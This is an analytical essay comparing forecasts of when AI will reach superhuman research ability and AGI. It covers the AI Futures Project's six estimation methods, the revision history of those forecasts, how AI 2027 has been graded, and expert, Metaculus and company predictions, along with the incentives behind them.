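Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the chance of SAR in 2027 was below 50%, "but not so far under". He would find it surprising but not shocking to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. One possible reading of that phrase is a 75–85% chance of something close to SAR by then. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

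Christiano's warning is about a catastrophe, so it can't be converted into odds of AGI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. The magazine reports that even within the AI safety community, most people think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

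The table leaves out one well-known forecast, "AGI 2027", because it comes with no definition, as Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich made it in October, as the last of his *State of AI Report*'s predictions for the next 12 months. He grades his predictions every year and counts one as correct only if all its conditions hold, which will be hard to judge without a definition. Of his previous ten predictions, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

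### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of SAR in six ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
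| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method starts from an estimate of how well current AI chooses and interprets experiments compared with human researchers. It then extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line to the level that SAR requires, with no further speedup from automation. The date is early because the recent pace is well above the historical one. It is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings.

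The labour uplift method extends employees' own reports of how much faster AI makes them. In August, Lifland and colleagues explained a simple version for the automated coder. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

time to target = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present coding uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. On these estimates, AI's help (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and reach the target in May 2028.

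The present uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound was 1.04, the bottom of the range in METR's trial of coding tools, which would push the date back to the spring of 2030. The doubling time is just as uncertain. The staff surveys implied about two months, or three and a half after a correction for Mythos Preview being unusually strong, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

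In November, the same approach gave mid-2028 for SAR. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may be too cautious and the self-reports may be too optimistic. Exponential curves can also greatly overestimate growth. Twyman notes that Anthropic's revenue, extended at its growth rate of early 2026, would have equalled world GDP in early 2028.

Another method extrapolates Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does at each level of automation, and gives a date of late 2027. It doesn't account for any speedup from the automation itself.

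The ECI method is based on how much AI's speed-up of software research grows with each point of capability. That growth factor has been rising, and if the staff reports are accurate, extending the rise in a straight line gives December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within 12 months, and the date becomes July 2027.

In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain an accelerating loop. SAR would come first, so it would arrive in 2027. The strength of that loop is one of the main points in dispute, so this result adds little for anyone who doubts that the loop is strong enough.

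The earliest date comes from filtering the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with settings drawn from the forecasters' own uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for SAR in those was February 2027. In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Unlike the straight-line method, these simulations also let automation speed up progress further. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most of the surviving simulations had grown faster than 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

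Filtering in this way treats the 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. Suppose, using invented figures, that SAR arrives by the end of 2027 in 90% of the simulations that reach 1.7 times and in 15% of the others. Filtering then puts the chance of SAR by that date at 90%. But when we allowed for METR's wide range, its measurement raised the probability of the faster case only from 4% to about 8%, which would raise the chance of SAR from 18% to just 21%. Which result is more reasonable depends on whether the model's old settings deserved any trust. Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong, although they haven't established why.

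The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's estimate, the automation levels and the staff surveys behind the uplift figures all come from Anthropic. If Anthropic has partly been catching up with its rivals, or if its employees overrate AI's help, most of these dates would shift later together.

The TED-AI forecast also depends on an assumption about speed. If SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, then in five of every seven futures where SAR arrives that year, AI goes from being the best researcher to being the best at nearly everything before the year ends. As recently as February, Lifland's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one. Those milestones are further apart than SAR and TED-AI, but the November forecast still seems to allow much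 less time than Lifland expected in February.

### How their dates have moved

The group moved its forecast dates later until the end of 2025 and has moved them earlier since. This table gives the medians for its two best-known forecasters.

| Date of forecast | Target | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
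| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

By the time Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved past 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. They also kept the date because changing it would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

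Most readers did not distinguish the most likely year from the median. When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the "doom timeline" had moved back by about three years. Kokotajlo said then that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own forecast as "around 2030".

The AI Futures Project said its new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it expected AI to speed up progress less before then. METR's November estimate bears directly on that assumption. If the estimate is right, the delay made in December 2025 was a mistake, and moving the dates earlier again is a sensible correction. The April change had other causes, including faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight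 to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did.

Large swings can still be a sign of poor forecasting, because the conservation rule limits how often they should happen. A forecaster who gives an event probability p should later raise it to q no more than p/q of the time, or the later forecasts would average more than p. Lifland's August percentiles imply about an 18% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, and SAR can't come before an automated coder. He now puts the chance of SAR by then above 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster should make a jump that large at most 36% of the time, so the change was a substantial surprise but doesn't show that his August forecast was unreasonable. It does suggest that the November dates could easily move by years again.

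### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they estimated about 75%. Their August review gave a range of 70–90%.

Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, these rates give the following dates.

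| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the same two milestones at mid-2028 and mid-2030, after allowing for the slower growth they expected in training compute and research staff.

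The 65% is an average of very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had intended to publish, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one they did publish, which contained an error. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, would have given an average of 75% in February.

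Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction rather than what AI can do in the real world. The authors' own estimate of uplift, the measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted.

The 17% figure from February is hard to reconcile with the November update, which put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change may be real, since the models of 2026 were much better at research engineering. But the February grade used the forecasters' own estimate of uplift, and the November one used METR's assessment of a single company, so the jump is reliable only if both are.

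### Experts and superforecasters

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than has occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most, appear in the first two rows.

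| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
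| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Forecasters' worst misses were on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody has formally validated the result, and doing so could take years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

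Most of these results have the same cause, so they don't count as five or six separate failures. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, and the new pace continued. He also points out that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. If AI advances twice as fast as the experts assumed, the three and a half years from the survey to the end of 2029 would bring roughly seven years of the progress they expected, and we estimate that the chance of AGI by then would rise from 6% to 12%. If it advances four times as fast, the chance would be 23%. These adjustments are probably too large, because people who misjudge benchmark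 scores may still be right about how long AI will take to master hundreds of occupations. The experts' good record of forecasting economic effects gives some support for this.

Older forecasts of AGI have also moved earlier. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report estimated how much compute AGI would need and when someone could afford it, and centred its forecast on the 2050s. By 2022, Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing that more compute would drive progress, but judges its original date about 20 years too late. Since AGI hasn't arrived, that judgment relies on newer forecasts, which could be wrong too.

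### Metaculus's easier question

The median forecasts on Metaculus's two AGI questions have moved in opposite directions. Between autumn 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later, from October 2027 to August 2028, although the record score on Epoch's index rose by more than 10 points in that time. The median for the harder version moved eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032.

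The easier question's unusual set of tests is a more likely explanation than AI having become slower at easy tasks and faster at hard ones. Developers today have little reason to build a single system that passes all the tests, and someone would have to organise the attempt. The median may therefore depend as much on when someone will try as on when AI will be capable.

The forecast date also moves later as time passes without a qualifying system. Neither effect is much evidence about AGI, so the later date is poor evidence that progress is slowing. Both medians also predate METR's November report.

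### Predictions from AI companies

Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months he examined, despite their reputation for exaggeration. Things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. Only one of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September had come true, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code.

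The two reviews differ partly because the ledger counts a forecast as missed once its date passes, while Todd considers how late the predicted event came. The ledger also covers the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, and five cases are too few to show much about anyone's accuracy.

OpenAI did meet one recent deadline, by its own measurements. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and that September it announced that it had one. Its next goal, an automated researcher, was then 18 months away, in March 2028. If that takes up to three times as long as planned, as the companies' six-month forecasts did, it would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. Applying a pattern from six-month forecasts to an 18-month goal is speculative, but it is a fairer starting point than accepting the goal as a forecast or ignoring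 it.

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a date that is now close. In 2025, Redwood Research thought the prediction was unlikely to come true, but gave the company some credit for making one. It also wished Anthropic had added more precise tests and earlier milestones, so that outsiders could judge the forecast sooner.

### Incentives and selection

AI companies benefit when people believe AGI is near, because that belief attracts investors and staff. They also have reasons to play down how close it is, since rapid progress invites regulation. Both motives are strong in late 2026, when the companies are raising huge sums while asking governments to help slow the field. We can therefore learn little from motives about which way a company's statements are biased, and it is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check them.

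METR is more independent, but it still has links to the companies. Mother Jones reports that someone who co-wrote the Anthropic assessment received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR has since made a rule that anyone in that position must withdraw. None of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, though METR has acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also needs Anthropic's permission to do this work, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. None of this shows that METR's estimate is too high, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would presumably have preferred a lower one.

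Both groups of forecasters also have selection problems. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it, and the group that warns about it most is small. Cotra and Christiano, two of the most prominent voices in November, are married. Superforecasters earned their reputations on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change often works well. That assumption would work badly in a field that changes as fast as AI.

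Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that company researchers' predictions of an automated coder by 2029 are still some evidence for one, because if nobody inside the companies expected it, that would be good evidence against it. They are right, but the effect is small. Suppose there is a 95% chance that some respected insiders would predict an automated coder by 2029 if one is coming by then, and a 75% chance if one isn't, because optimists join AI companies either way. Hearing such predictions then multiplies the odds by less than 1.3.

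Sceptics have reputations to defend too. Marcus called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. Changing his mind would be hard for him, just as sticking with later dates would have been hard for the *AI 2027* group if it had enjoyed being early. The group moved its dates both later and earlier within a year, which is some evidence that it responds to data.

### How much depends on one report

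Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment is the biggest single reason for their new forecast. In thezvi, Mowshowitz describes Christiano's and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's updates as part of the same reaction. Four METR researchers produced the assessment in 11 weeks, and most of the evidence behind it isn't public. If its central estimate is wrong, all of these forecasts will probably be wrong too.

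Mowshowitz is a partial exception. He explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he already believed the companies' own accounts of their progress, so his odds depend less on METR and more on the companies. Clark's and Greenblatt's forecasts came months before the report, so they don't depend on it. Clark gave 60% and Greenblatt 26% for similar milestones by the end of 2028, which suggests how far apart well-informed people were before November.

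The AI Futures Project published its update on 10 November, eight days before OpenAI released its own data. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's version of the capabilities index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. It would have risen by about 24 points a year at 1.7 times Epoch's rate for the frontier. A speed-up that began only in the summer of 2026 would hardly show in a 15-month average, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. But OpenAI's data should move a forecast based mainly on Anthropic somewhat later, and so should the weak results on real tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

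### Disagreements over words and over facts

Some of the spread in the first table would disappear if everyone forecast the same thing, but in some cases a common definition would widen the gap. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that still works under human supervision. Lifland and colleagues think a system that outperforms the best human team without any human involvement will probably arrive before then. OpenAI is aiming for an easier target at a later date, so it appears to expect slower progress than the dates alone suggest.

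Definitions explain more of the difference between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute, but far from all of it. The institute's AGI has to be on sale and recognised by its panel, while TED-AI only has to exist. Even if it took a decade to get from TED-AI to a product the panel recognised, the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range would imply a 50% chance of one by the end of 2037, compared with about 19% from the experts' answers, spread evenly. To close that gap, the experts would have to change their view of AI as well as their definition.

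Hassabis and Karpathy agree that models still can't learn from experience. Hassabis thinks AGI could still arrive in 2028 or 2029, while Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade. They disagree about how hard the remaining research is, and no benchmark of current models can settle that. LeCun's claim is about language models, not AGI in general, and he gives no date. Someone could accept his claim and still expect AGI by 2029 if they thought another approach would work quickly.

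We can infer almost nothing about 2029 from Marcus's view that GPT-6 Astra isn't AGI. Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz would agree with him about Astra, since both are still forecasting when AI will reach SAR. The three disagree about what the next few models will be able to do.
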